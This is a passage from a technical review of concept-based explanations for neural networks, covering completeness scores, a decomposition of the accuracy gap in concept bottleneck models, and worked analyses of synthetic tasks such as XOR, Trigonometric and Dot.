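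Chance agreement is one half and the network's agreement with itself is 1, so the rescaled score is $\eta = (S - \tfrac12)/(1 - \tfrac12)$, which is the average margin.

In this case, $g$ can be found by counting, without training. Counting also works for several yes-or-no concepts, with one majority guess per combination. With a long list of concepts, most combinations never occur in the data, so a trained $g$ has to generalise to new ones.

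The score can be high even when a concept never changes the guess. Suppose a fifth of all X-rays show swelling, and a network reports a fracture in 20% of those and in none of the others. The majority guess is "no fracture" with or without swelling. Because the network rarely reports fractures, this guess matches its output on 96% of X-rays, so $S$ is 0.96 and the rescaled score is 0.92. If the zero point were the accuracy of the best constant guess, the score would be 0.

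In this example, swelling is necessary for a fracture report but far from sufficient. The axiomatic paper uses this distinction to separate the older methods. It relates the completeness score to sufficiency, meaning how well the concept determines the output. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a version of TCAV measures necessity, meaning how strongly the concept is present when the network gives a certain output. A concept can score high on one measure and low on the other.

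### Dependence on the network and on the map $g$

The denominator of the completeness score depends on the accuracy of one particular network, so a weak network is easy to explain fully. If a network is right 60% of the time on two balanced classes and the concepts also allow 60%, the score is 1. If a better network reaches 95% and the concepts still allow 60%, the score is 0.22. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 review chapter that the score does not consider task performance. This is reasonable for their purpose, because an explanation of a poor network should account for what that network does, including its mistakes.

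Their version for the dataset's labels alone uses $1 - a_r$ as the denominator. On the shortened CUB list of Marcou and colleagues, the true concepts gave 84.9% accuracy and the unconstrained network gave 64.8%. This version of the score is at least 0.85 for that list, whereas dividing by the network's accuracy gives 1.31.

The score also depends on how flexible $g$ is. Yeh and colleagues allow anything from a linear map to a deep network, and used two layers with 500 hidden units in their experiments. If the label is the parity of two concepts, $h$ is a single linear layer and $g$ is linear, the concepts allow at most 75% accuracy and score 0.5, although they determine the label. A larger $g$ could bring the score to 1. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) makes the same point about bottleneck models with a side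 channel. If the label is the parity of two concepts and the label predictor is linear, the model needs its side channel to be accurate, even though the concepts are sufficient. A low completeness score may therefore indicate a weak or badly trained $g$ rather than a missing concept.

At the other extreme, a fully flexible $g$ undermines the first reason for freezing $h$. If $h$ outputs each label for some set of activations, $g can map any concept score to activations that produce any given label. The frozen part then places no limit on accuracy, and the numerator is the accuracy of the best possible predictor from the concept scores. The network's parameters affect the result only to the extent that $g$ is too limited to compensate for them. The second reason, that freezing $h$ requires less computation, still holds.

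Kůr and colleagues treat the two ideas as separate quantities. *Model completeness error* is the smallest error that any eligible predictor can achieve from the concepts. *Fidelity error* is the error that remains when a decoder rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and the network's own $h$ does the rest. They prove that

$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error},$$

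where reconstruction error is the distance between the rebuilt and the original activations, and $L$ is the most that $h$ can magnify a difference in activations. Rebuilding the layer exactly therefore guarantees completeness, but a set can be complete even if the rebuilt activations are far from the originals. The bound may also be loose in practice. Yeh and colleagues warn that deep networks can turn very small differences into very different outputs, which would make $L$ large.

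Reviewers of the NeurIPS paper raised several of these choices. One objected that the design of $g$, the layer and the threshold all affect the result, and that picking the layer by moving back from the output until "the user is happy with" it is hardly a quantitative rule. The reply satisfied this reviewer. There is also some evidence about the threshold, since on the shapes both the completeness score and the match with the true shapes stayed above 0.93 for $\beta$ between 0 and 0.3.

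### What the concept scores contain

A concept bottleneck model usually passes on one number per concept. The concept score of Yeh and colleagues keeps one number per concept for each patch of the image, so at the VGG-16 layer five concepts produce 245 numbers. These can show where a concept appears in the image and how much of the image it covers. For example, every image might contain a cross and a circle, with the label depending on whether the cross is to the left of the circle. Knowing that both shapes are present would not help predict the label, but their patch scores could determine it completely.

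One reviewer asked why the method did not pool the patches into a single average or maximum. Yeh and colleagues keep the patches separate because they want concepts tied to particular parts of an input, such as an animal's head or the grass behind it, which people can recognise more easily. This suits the search for concepts, but it also means that a high score for "cross" and "circle" does not carry over to a bottleneck model that receives only two yes-or-no values. Kůr and colleagues distinguish the two cases by defining one function for the full representation of a concept and another that reduces it to a single number for its presence.

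A high score also does not show that the concepts mean anything to people. In the 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues define the concept scores without the threshold or the scaling, and note that even a random direction carries some information about the label. In that version, 512 random directions determine all 512 activations of a patch if the directions are linearly independent. The best $g$ can then rebuild the layer, so the completeness score is at least 1.

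PCA directions also tend to preserve much of a layer's information. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call extremely stringent, these directions maximise a squared-error proxy for the completeness score. But people find them hard to interpret. In a study with ten participants, each saw four image patches for a concept from AwA and picked which of three other patches belonged with them. They were right 73% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The study used only three concepts per method, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

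Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that if a set of concepts scores high but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something that is hard to explain, so their search rewards recognisable concepts as well as complete ones. It still found a concept for grass that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. If a network uses the background, any complete explanation needs such a concept, and a list of body parts alone would score lower. According to the 2022 chapter, concepts that researchers have cleaned of misleading correlations may never be fully complete, because the input still contains those correlations.

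The score also works with concepts that people have named. *CEBaB* (2022) applies it to language models, using a 500-unit $g$ and directions for four aspects of a restaurant review: food, service, ambiance and noise. Every model scored above 0.9. The directions came from the models' activations, so they may contain more information than the four annotations do.

### Raw accuracy under the same name

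Later papers use the name "completeness score" for other calculations. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) study graph neural networks, which classify structures of linked points such as molecules. They group the activations of the last graph layer into $k$ clusters and treat each cluster as a concept. They cite Yeh and colleagues for their completeness score, but compute it as the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts the label from the clusters. Their calculation does not use a frozen $h$ or adjust for chance or for the network's own accuracy.

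On Mutagenicity, a set of molecules that the network sorts by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, the score is 0.713 and the network's accuracy is 0.869. Magister and colleagues write that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset, but random guessing between the two classes would score about 0.5. The last column below shows Magister and colleagues' figures after the rescaling used by Yeh and colleagues, with chance set at one divided by the number of classes.

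| Dataset | Classes | Reported completeness | Network accuracy | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 0.58 |
| BA-Community | 8 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 0.64 |
| Tree-Cycles | 2 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.99 |
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 1.01 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 1.17 |

The rescaling reverses the order of the first two datasets. Mutagenicity has the higher reported score, but its concepts recover less of the network's accuracy above chance. Magister and colleagues suggest that $k$ was too small for Mutagenicity. For BA-Community, an artificial network of linked points with small house-shaped attachments, they suggest that the many points outside the houses dominated the clusters. The number of clusters affects the score, which on BA-Shapes was 0.810 with five clusters, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen.

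On four of the paper's seven datasets, the reported score is higher than the network's accuracy. The paper describes the tree's target only as "the output label". If this is the correct label, the tree was more accurate than the network it was meant to explain. If it is the network's own output, the score and the accuracy measure different things, and it is not surprising that the score is higher.

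## From completeness to the accuracy gap: what the inference assumes

A complete set of concepts doesn't guarantee that a bottleneck model will be as accurate as an unconstrained network. Espinosa Zarlenga calls completeness an implicit assumption behind most concept-based models, but a gap of zero depends on several other assumptions too. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The concepts carry all the information about the label that the input carries.
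2. The label predictor can use that information.
3. The concept detector recovers the concepts from the input.
4. Nothing else about the input reaches the label predictor.
5. The unconstrained network is close to the best accuracy that the input allows.

Together these imply a gap of zero. A complete set of concepts can still leave a gap if the label is the parity of two concepts and the label predictor is linear, or if a concept describes a wing that isn't visible in the detector's input. The bottleneck model may even be more accurate than the unconstrained network if that network has had too little training data.

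The assumption that the label predictor receives only the concepts matters most for the reverse inference, from a zero accuracy gap to a complete concept set. Extra information can do little except reduce accuracy when the concepts are already sufficient, but it can make up for what they lack when they are not, so the gap may close even though the set is incomplete.

### An identity for the gap

Five accuracies, all measured on the same test data, make it possible to assign each point of the gap to a cause. *B* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from the input, and *K* is the best from the true concepts. *L* is the concept-only accuracy of the chosen kind of label predictor, which trains on the true concepts and receives them at test time. *M* is the accuracy of the full bottleneck model, and *D* that of the unconstrained network. Then

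$$D - M = (B-K) + (K-L) + (L-M) - (B-D).$$

| Term | What it measures | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| *B* − *K* | Information missing from the concepts | Yes, if annotators know more than the input shows |
| *K* − *L* | Limits of the label predictor | No |
| *L* − *M* | Cost of using predicted concepts instead of true ones | Yes, through leakage or a side channel |
| *B* − *D* | Shortfall of the unconstrained network | No |

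The identity holds for any values of the five numbers, because *B*, *K* and *L* cancel. Completeness concerns only *B* − *K*. Suppose that *B* is 95%, *K* is 90%, *L* is 88%, *M* is 80% and *D* is 85%. The gap and the loss from missing concepts are both 5 points, but only by coincidence. If *K* were 95% and *L* were 93%, with the other numbers unchanged, missing concepts would cause no loss and the gap would still be 5 points.

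For photographs, *B* and *K* are unknown, but a researcher can measure *L*, *M* and *D*. The measurable version of the identity is $D-M = (D-L) + (L-M)$. A low *L* may come from missing concepts or from a poor label predictor. Even when *L* is high, the gap can still be large if the detector fails.

### How much accuracy missing concepts cost

A set of concepts can be close to complete in bits without being close in accuracy. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) proves an upper bound on the best possible error rate after discarding features, based on how much information about the label is lost. The tightness of such a bound depends on how noisy the label is. If the input determines the label, the bound of Hellman and Raviv applies, and losing 0.014 bits lowers the best accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Now suppose there are two equally common labels, every input favours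 one of them with probability 57%, and the concepts carry no information about which one. The loss is also about 0.014 bits, but the best accuracy falls from 57% to 50%.

The cost also depends on how the missing concepts relate to the ones on the list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derive a formula for *K* in a simple model. The concepts are normally distributed, a score is a weighted sum of all of them plus noise, and the label is whether the score is positive. The best accuracy from the known concepts is

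$$K = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the variance of the part of the score that the known concepts can predict, and $N$ is the variance of the rest.

Suppose a known concept $c_1$ has variance 1 and a missing concept is $c_2 = a\,c_1 + e$, where $e$ is independent of $c_1$ and also has variance 1. The score is $c_1 + c_2$, without noise, and the input reveals both concepts, so *B* is 100%. The known concept predicts $(1+a)c_1$, so $S = (1+a)^2$ and $N = 1$. If the two concepts are unrelated ($a = 0$), *K* is 75%. If they tend to rise together ($a = 0.5$), *K* is 81%, because the known concept partly stands in for the missing one. With $a = -0.5$, *K* falls to 65%. With $a = -1$, *K* is 50%, so the known concept is useless on its own, although it has a weight of 1 in the true rule. Across these four cases, removing the one concept lowers accuracy by 19 to 50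 points.

Parisini and colleagues also trained networks on 600 artificial datasets from this kind of model. Bottleneck models were less accurate when correlations with the missing concepts conflicted with correlations among the known concepts than when they reinforced them. Unconstrained networks did about equally well in both conditions, so the task itself was not harder when the correlations conflicted.

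Researchers can also reduce *B* − *K* by changing the label. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of its knee concepts only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting these concepts to zero for everyone else, which made most X-rays of grades 0 and 1 indistinguishable by their concepts. They therefore merged the two grades, which made the concept set more nearly complete without adding a concept but also made the diagnosis coarser.

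### When annotations contain more than the image

*K* can exceed *B* because annotators sometimes know things that the image doesn't show. Some of the knee annotations had fractional grades, such as 1.2 for joint-space narrowing, to record change over time. Koh and colleagues removed the fractions because nobody could deduce them from a single X-ray. If they had kept them, a label predictor given the true concepts could have used a patient's history that no detector could supply. The zeros for unassessed participants have a similar effect, since a nonzero value for bone spurs means that the patient had arthritis in some knee at some time. CUB's class-level lists are another example, because they describe even the hidden parts of a bird.

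A bottleneck model can't benefit from such information at test time. Its only input is the image, so its accuracy cannot exceed *B*. If *K* exceeds *B*, the first term of the identity is negative, and a loss in later terms has to cancel it. A very high concept-only accuracy may therefore reflect the annotators more than what a model could achieve.

The same effect occurs in the linear setting that Koh and colleagues analysed. The concept set is complete in that setting, but the true concepts predict the label better than the input does because the label depends on the noisy concepts. For example, suppose there are 100 independent inputs with variance 1, 10 concepts with noise of variance 1, and a label with noise of variance 10. With 1,000 training examples for each regression, the mean squared errors are approximately as follows.

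| Predictor | Corresponds to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best from the true concepts | *K* | 10.0 |
| Fitted label predictor, true concepts | *L* | 10.1 |
| Best from the input | *B* | 11.0 |
| Independent bottleneck model | *M* | 11.2 |
| Direct regression from the input | *D* | 12.2 |

The bottleneck model's error is 1.0 lower than the direct regression's. Because these are errors, each difference in the identity changes sign. The true concepts' advantage over the input contributes −1.0, fitting the label predictor adds 0.1, and replacing true concepts with predicted ones adds 1.1. These sum to 0.2, which is how far the bottleneck model's error is above the best possible error from the input. The direct regression's error is 1.2 above it because it must estimate 100 weights from a much noisier target.

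### The label predictor, the detector and leakage

Changing the label predictor can move a loss from one term of the identity to another without changing the gap. In their knee models, Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that turns concepts into a grade with a linear predictor. The models were about as accurate as before, but correcting their concept values at test time helped less, which Koh and colleagues could not explain. It seems that *L* fell while *M* stayed about the same, so *K* − *L* grew and *L* − *M* shrank.

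Leakage can make *L* − *M* negative. For example, if the detector is usually more confident about the black wings of one species than those of another, its predicted values separate the two species even though the true values do not. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses this comparison to measure leakage. It trains one linear classifier on true concepts and another on predicted ones, and counts only the cases in which the predicted concepts score better.

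Detection errors and leakage can also cancel, so an *L* − *M* of zero doesn't prove that the detector is good. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* cautions that part of a difference between label predictors may come from how each was trained, rather than from a separate route for information. An extra route also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a model that encodes a missing concept but makes little use of it.

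### The unconstrained network is not the best possible

Although *B* is unknown for photographs, any network more accurate than the baseline gives an estimated lower bound on *B* − *D*. On CUB, the network that Koh and colleagues trained to predict concepts as an extra task had an error rate 1.3 percentage points lower than that of their unconstrained network, so the baseline was probably at least 1.3 points below the best possible accuracy.

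A weak baseline makes any concept set look better. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that, on six datasets, bottleneck models match or exceed the accuracy of the "teacher" networks they were built from. If a model with access only to the image beats its teacher, the teacher was not using all the information in the image. Such a result can help someone who wants to replace the teacher, but it doesn't show that the concepts are complete.

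### A theorem about incomplete concepts and scarce data

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compare the loss from missing concepts with the shortfall of an unconstrained model that has little data. In their setup, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the embedding of a photograph produced by CLIP, a network trained on images and text. The correct answer is a noiseless weighted sum of these numbers. A concept is a direction in the same space, and its value is also a weighted sum of the input's numbers. Inputs vary equally in all directions.

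Both models are linear and fitted by least squares to $n$ examples, where $n$ is at most $d$. The baseline uses all $d$ numbers, and the concept model uses $k$ concept values. Risk is the mean squared error on new inputs. The misspecification, $\varepsilon$, is the squared length of the part of the correct weights that lies outside the concept directions. The theorem gives the concept model's risk as

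$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_b + n\left(\frac1d + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where $R_b$ is the baseline's risk.

With 100 dimensions, 10 concepts and 50 examples, this is $0.554\,R_b + 0.748\,\varepsilon$. If the correct weights have a squared length of 1, the baseline's risk is $1 - n/d = 0.5$, since 50 examples determine on average half of a rule in 100 dimensions. The concept model's risk is then $0.277 + 0.748\,\varepsilon$, which is below 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.30. The concept model can therefore have a lower risk than the baseline even if its concepts miss over a quarter of the rule.

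More data help the baseline learn the whole rule, but the concept model can never learn the part outside its concepts. At 100 examples, the baseline's risk is zero and the concept model's is $\varepsilon$, so the concept model does worse than the baseline if its concepts miss any part of the rule.

The formula gives the wrong risk for a complete set. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and 50 examples, it gives 0.277, but the risk should be zero because, without noise, 10 examples are enough to solve for 10 concept weights exactly. The error comes from a step in the proof that splits the pseudoinverse of a product into two pseudoinverses, which isn't generally valid here. The resulting formula describes a model that fits weights to all 100 numbers and then discards the part outside the concept directions.

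For a linear model fitted to the concept values themselves, with normally distributed inputs and $n > k+1$, the risk is

$$R_C = \frac{n-1}{n-k-1}\,\varepsilon.$$

The last two columns below show how large $\varepsilon$ can be before the concept model loses its advantage.

| Examples | Baseline risk | Concept risk in the theorem | Limit on ε, theorem | Limit on ε, direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
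| 20 | 0.80 | 0.657 + 0.358ε | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.277 + 0.748ε | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.020 + 0.989ε | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0 | ε | 0 | 0 |

The correction doesn't change the main conclusion that an incomplete concept set can outperform the baseline when there are few examples but does worse when there are many. It does slightly change the explanation. The coefficient of $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of examples in the theorem but falls towards 1 in the direct fit, where missing concepts matter more with more examples only because the baseline improves faster.

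The concepts still have to be well chosen, because ten random directions out of 100 would miss 90% of the rule on average, far above any limit in the table.

In the identity, $\varepsilon$ corresponds to *B* − *K* and the baseline's risk to *B* − *D*. The theorem leaves out most of what can make these two quantities differ. It assumes exact concept values, so there are no detector errors and no leakage. It also assumes that the correct rule is linear, which suits a linear label predictor. Finally, the theorem concerns squared error, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy, because a classifier only needs to give the right label the highest score.

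Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar discuss noisy concepts separately. If the noise in one concept has the same variance as the concept itself, least squares halves that concept's weight on average and also biases the weights of related concepts.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and MetaShift

To test the predictions, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 for concepts such as "webbed feet" and measured how well each matched a photograph's CLIP embedding. They trained linear models on between 40 and 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. As predicted, small concept sets did better when there were few training images, and larger sets did better when there were many. But they had chosen the concepts by trying candidates on splits of the CIFAR-10 training set, so even the models trained on 40 images may have benefited indirectly from many more labels.

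On CUB and on datasets of food and textures, the concept model was more accurate than a linear classifier on the full embedding when there were fewer than ten training images per class, but the classifier overtook it as the number grew. CUB's usual training set has about thirty photographs per species, beyond the range where the concept model had its clearest advantage. The embedding was also fixed, and a network trained on the images themselves could overtake the concept model at a different number of images.

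MetaShift groups photographs by context, such as dogs on boats or dogs with shelves, so researchers can train on one context and test on another. The concept model beat the classifier on all 12 of these tests, typically by more than 10 points. For a related experiment with cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, the researchers checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings. Leaving out the surroundings may make a concept list less complete for the training photographs, but it helped when the surroundings changed.

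## Small artificial tasks with known completeness

For photographs, nobody knows *B*, the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the input, or *K*, the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the true concepts. In an artificial task, the researcher writes the rule that produces the label, so anyone can calculate both. Mahinpei and colleagues built several such tasks in 2021. In 2022, a paper on a new kind of bottleneck model adapted one of them and added others. Researchers still test new models on these tasks and on tasks derived from them.

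### Irrelevant concepts and missing concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues began with concepts that carry no information about the label. They removed every four and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then trained a bottleneck model to tell odd digits from even ones. The only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both are false for every remaining image, so a model using their true values can reach at most 50% accuracy. The bottleneck model reached 69%, although its concept detector was trained without the odd-or-even labels. The detector's "four" values still varied from image to image, roughly along the direction in which the images vary most. Position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

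In another test, the input was a point on a plane, the concepts were three regions of the plane, and the boundary between the two labels cut across the regions. A network given each point's true region was right 74.5% of the time, and a network given the point itself was right 99.3% of the time. A soft, sequentially trained bottleneck model reached 95.9%. Its three concept values preserved almost all of the plane's layout, so the label predictor could find the boundary nearly as well as it could from the points themselves. When Mahinpei and colleagues compressed the same values into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The gap between the bottleneck model and the network given the point itself therefore grew from 3.4 to 9.8 percentage points, although the concepts, annotations and task stayed the same.

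Even meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and defined each concept by which side of a random hyperplane in pixel space an image fell on. Accuracy in telling odd digits from even ones rose as they added more of these concepts. Soft concept values always gave higher accuracy than hard ones, and with enough concepts their accuracy approached the 99% of a network that used the pixels directly.

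Their most influential task uses the majority rule described earlier for red birds. Three independent numbers come from a normal distribution centred on zero. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is whether at least two of them are. The model receives only seven features computed from the numbers, such as $\sin(h)+h$ for a number $h$. Because $\sin(h)+h$ always increases with $h$, the features determine the numbers and *B* is 100%, although Mahinpei and colleagues call these functions non-invertible.

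They then withheld the third concept and estimated the best possible accuracy at about 83%, reasoning that two of the three concepts supply two thirds of the information and that a guess at the third is right half the time. The correct figure is 75%, as in the red-bird example. Their network, trained on the two true concepts, scored exactly 75%.

A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy whenever the weight $\lambda$ on concept errors was 0.1 or less. Its two concept values also carried information about the missing concept. Each value ranked a random case with the missing concept above a random case without it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an unrelated value. With a large $\lambda$, accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network. Adding a third, unsupervised unit for the missing concept did not fix this, since the unit matched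 the missing concept in only some training runs.

Mahinpei and colleagues also give an example in which completeness depends on how the concepts are worded. Shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" predict sales correctly about half the time, which is no better than chance. Replacing them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" makes the set complete without adding a concept.

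### Four tasks from 2022

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed three artificial tasks and one based on photographs of faces.

| Task | Concepts | Label | Best accuracy from true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Whether each of two numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.5 | Whether exactly one concept is true | 100% |
| Trigonometric | Whether each of $h_1, h_2, h_3$ is positive | Whether $h_1 + h_2 > 0$ | 75% |
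| Dot | Whether the arrow $v_1$ points towards (1, 1), and whether $v_2$ points towards (−1, −1) | Whether $v_1$ and $v_2$ point the same way | 75% |
| CelebA | Six yes-or-no attributes of a face | Which of 256 combinations of eight attributes the face has | About 25%, under assumptions |

The Trigonometric task uses the same seven features as Mahinpei and colleagues but a different label, which depends on the sign of $h_1 + h_2$. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign, their sum has that sign too, so the concepts determine the label. If the signs differ, the label depends on which number is further from zero, which the concepts don't encode. Each case covers half of the examples, so the best accuracy is again 75%. The third concept doesn't affect the label.

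In Dot, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are random arrows on a plane, and they "point the same way" if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The input contains their sum and difference, from which a network can recover both arrows. Each concept indicates which half of the plane one arrow is in. Two random arrows are within 90 degrees of each other 75% of the time if they are in the same half and 25% of the time if they are in opposite halves, so the best guess from the concepts alone is right 75% of the time.

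The Trigonometric and Dot concepts are thus equally complete when measured by accuracy, with a completeness score of 0.5 if chance is 50%. But the Trigonometric concepts keep 0.5 bits of information, while the Dot concepts keep only 0.19. Two concepts and one concept differed in the same way under the majority rule.

For the last task, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They picked the eight attributes closest to an even split and made each of the $2^8 = 256$ combinations a class, but gave the models annotations for only six of the attributes. If the other two were evenly split and independent of everything else, a predictor given the correct values of the six would be left with four equally likely classes and would be right 25% of the time.

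### Concepts as vectors

The same paper introduced the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single value. For concept $i$, the network computes two vectors from the input, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent". A small scoring layer reads both and outputs the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

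$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-.$$

The label predictor, a single linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all concepts. To correct a concept, a person sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training simulates these corrections by replacing each probability with the true value a quarter of the time.

Each vector had 128 numbers in the artificial tasks and 16 in the CelebA task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared this design with hard and soft bottleneck models and with a hybrid, which has one value per concept plus enough unsupervised units to match the embedding model's total. For XOR, the hybrid had 2 concept values and 254 unsupervised units. All models used joint training and a linear label predictor. The unconstrained network had the hybrid's architecture but no concept supervision.

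### Results and the reasons for them

The table gives task accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Best from true concepts | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Embedding | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Trigonometric | 75 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Dot | 75 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CelebA | about 25 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |

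XOR has a complete concept set, but both the hard and the soft model have a gap of 48 points. The gap comes from the linear label predictor, which can reach at most 75% accuracy on such a label. Ordinary training doesn't reach even 75%, because it minimises the error of the predicted probabilities, and for a linear predictor on XOR this error is lowest when every combination gets a probability of one half.

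The soft detector could have avoided the problem by outputting, for example, (0.4, 0.4) when neither concept is true, (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.6) when one is, and (1, 1) when both are. Every value would be on the correct side of 0.5, and the label would be positive exactly when the two values add up to less than 0.7. Soft values make this kind of leakage possible, but training didn't produce such a code, presumably because values like 0.4 and 0.6 increase the penalty on concept errors.

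Leakage happens easily in the Trigonometric task. A detector tends to be more confident that $h_1$ is positive when $h_1$ is far above zero, so its confidence reflects the size of the number as well as its sign. Suppose each detector applies the usual S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-h})$. For $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = -1$, the hard values are 1 and 0, which do not determine the label. The soft values are 0.88 and 0.27, which add up to more than 1. With this function, the sum exceeds 1 exactly when $h_1 + h_2 > 0$, so a linear label predictor can be right every time. The hard model scored 77.8%, slightly above its ceiling of 75%, but with only 600 test examples a difference of that size could be due to chance.

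Dot has the same 75% ceiling, but its soft model did no better than guessing. Its label is a noisy version of XOR, and neither concept predicts it alone, so a linear predictor again learns nothing. The ceiling would remain 75% even if each soft value revealed exactly how far its arrow reaches along the reference direction, because the label also depends on how far the arrows reach sideways. A more flexible label predictor could close the gap on XOR, but on Dot it could not exceed 75% unless the concept values also leaked information about the sideways reach.

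The identity from the previous section makes the comparison exact for the soft models. The figures are in percentage points. *L* is 50% for XOR and Dot, because a linear predictor trained on the true concepts reaches only that accuracy, and *B* is 100% throughout.

| Task | Missing from the concepts (*B* − *K*) | Label predictor (*K* − *L*) | Predicted instead of true concepts (*L* − *M*) | Shortfall of the unconstrained network (*B* − *D*) | Gap |
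|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 50 | −1.4 | 0.7 | 47.9 |
| Trigonometric | 25 | 0 | −23.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Dot | 25 | 25 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 49.4 |

Trigonometric and Dot are equally complete in accuracy, but Trigonometric has almost no gap and Dot has a gap of 49 points. Completeness measured in bits doesn't predict the gap either, because XOR is complete by both measures and its gap is nearly as large as Dot's. For the hard models, the gaps are 48, 21 and 50 points, so the complete set still has a much larger gap than one of the incomplete sets.

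The hybrid and embedding models came within a point of the unconstrained network on all three artificial tasks. To solve XOR, the embedding model must store information about one concept in the other concept's vector. If each vector depended only on whether its own concept was true, a linear layer would add up one contribution per concept, and no such sum can solve XOR. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that all input information in the embedding model flows through concepts, but the vectors can carry more than whether each concept is true. Parisini and colleagues explain that this is possible because training supervises the probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ but not the vectors that the label predictor receives, so any amount of information can pass through them. A small gap for an embedding model is therefore no evidence that its concepts are complete.

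The hybrid and embedding models differ more when a person corrects their concepts. On CUB and CelebA, corrections clearly improved the embedding model but had little effect on the hybrid, whose label predictor could rely on the free units.

### The CelebA task is less clear-cut

The hard model's 24.2% accuracy is close to the 25% ceiling, but probably by coincidence. A model gets the class right only if it gets all eight attributes right, and the unconstrained network did so for only 26.8% of faces. If its errors on the eight attributes were independent, it would be about 85% accurate on each. A bottleneck model that matched that accuracy on six attributes and guessed the other two at random would score about 9%.

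The hard model did much better than that, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The most likely one is that the missing attributes are independent of the rest. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) describes the five most frequent concepts in this task as highly correlated. The other two attributes may therefore be partly predictable from the six known ones, which would put the true ceiling well above 25%.

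The hard model is only 2.6 points behind the unconstrained network, and the embedding model is 3.8 points ahead of it. Neither figure shows that the concept set is nearly complete. The unconstrained network had only about 12,000 small training images for 256 classes, and its accuracy is so low that a bottleneck model could not fall far behind it.

### How later papers used the tasks

In their main text, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give Dot and CelebA as examples of incomplete concepts, and XOR and Trigonometric as examples of labels that aren't linear in the concepts. This grouping is misleading because hard (yes-or-no) Trigonometric concepts are as incomplete as Dot's, and Dot's label isn't linear either. They do say in the appendix that they designed the Trigonometric label so that yes-or-no concepts couldn't determine it.

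Barbiero and colleagues reused all four tasks, with a different split of the CelebA attributes, and likewise named only CelebA and Dot as lacking information by construction. Their model builds a logical rule for each input from concept vectors, then applies it to the concepts' truth values. They list four Trigonometric test cases that the model got wrong and attribute the errors to mispredicted concepts. In all four, the first concept is false and the second is true, a combination that does not determine the label. Incompleteness could explain these errors even if every concept value was correct.

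*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) followed the example of the irrelevant digit concepts, using artificial clusters of points whose concepts carry no information about the label. Soft models were highly accurate on these clusters, but rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%.

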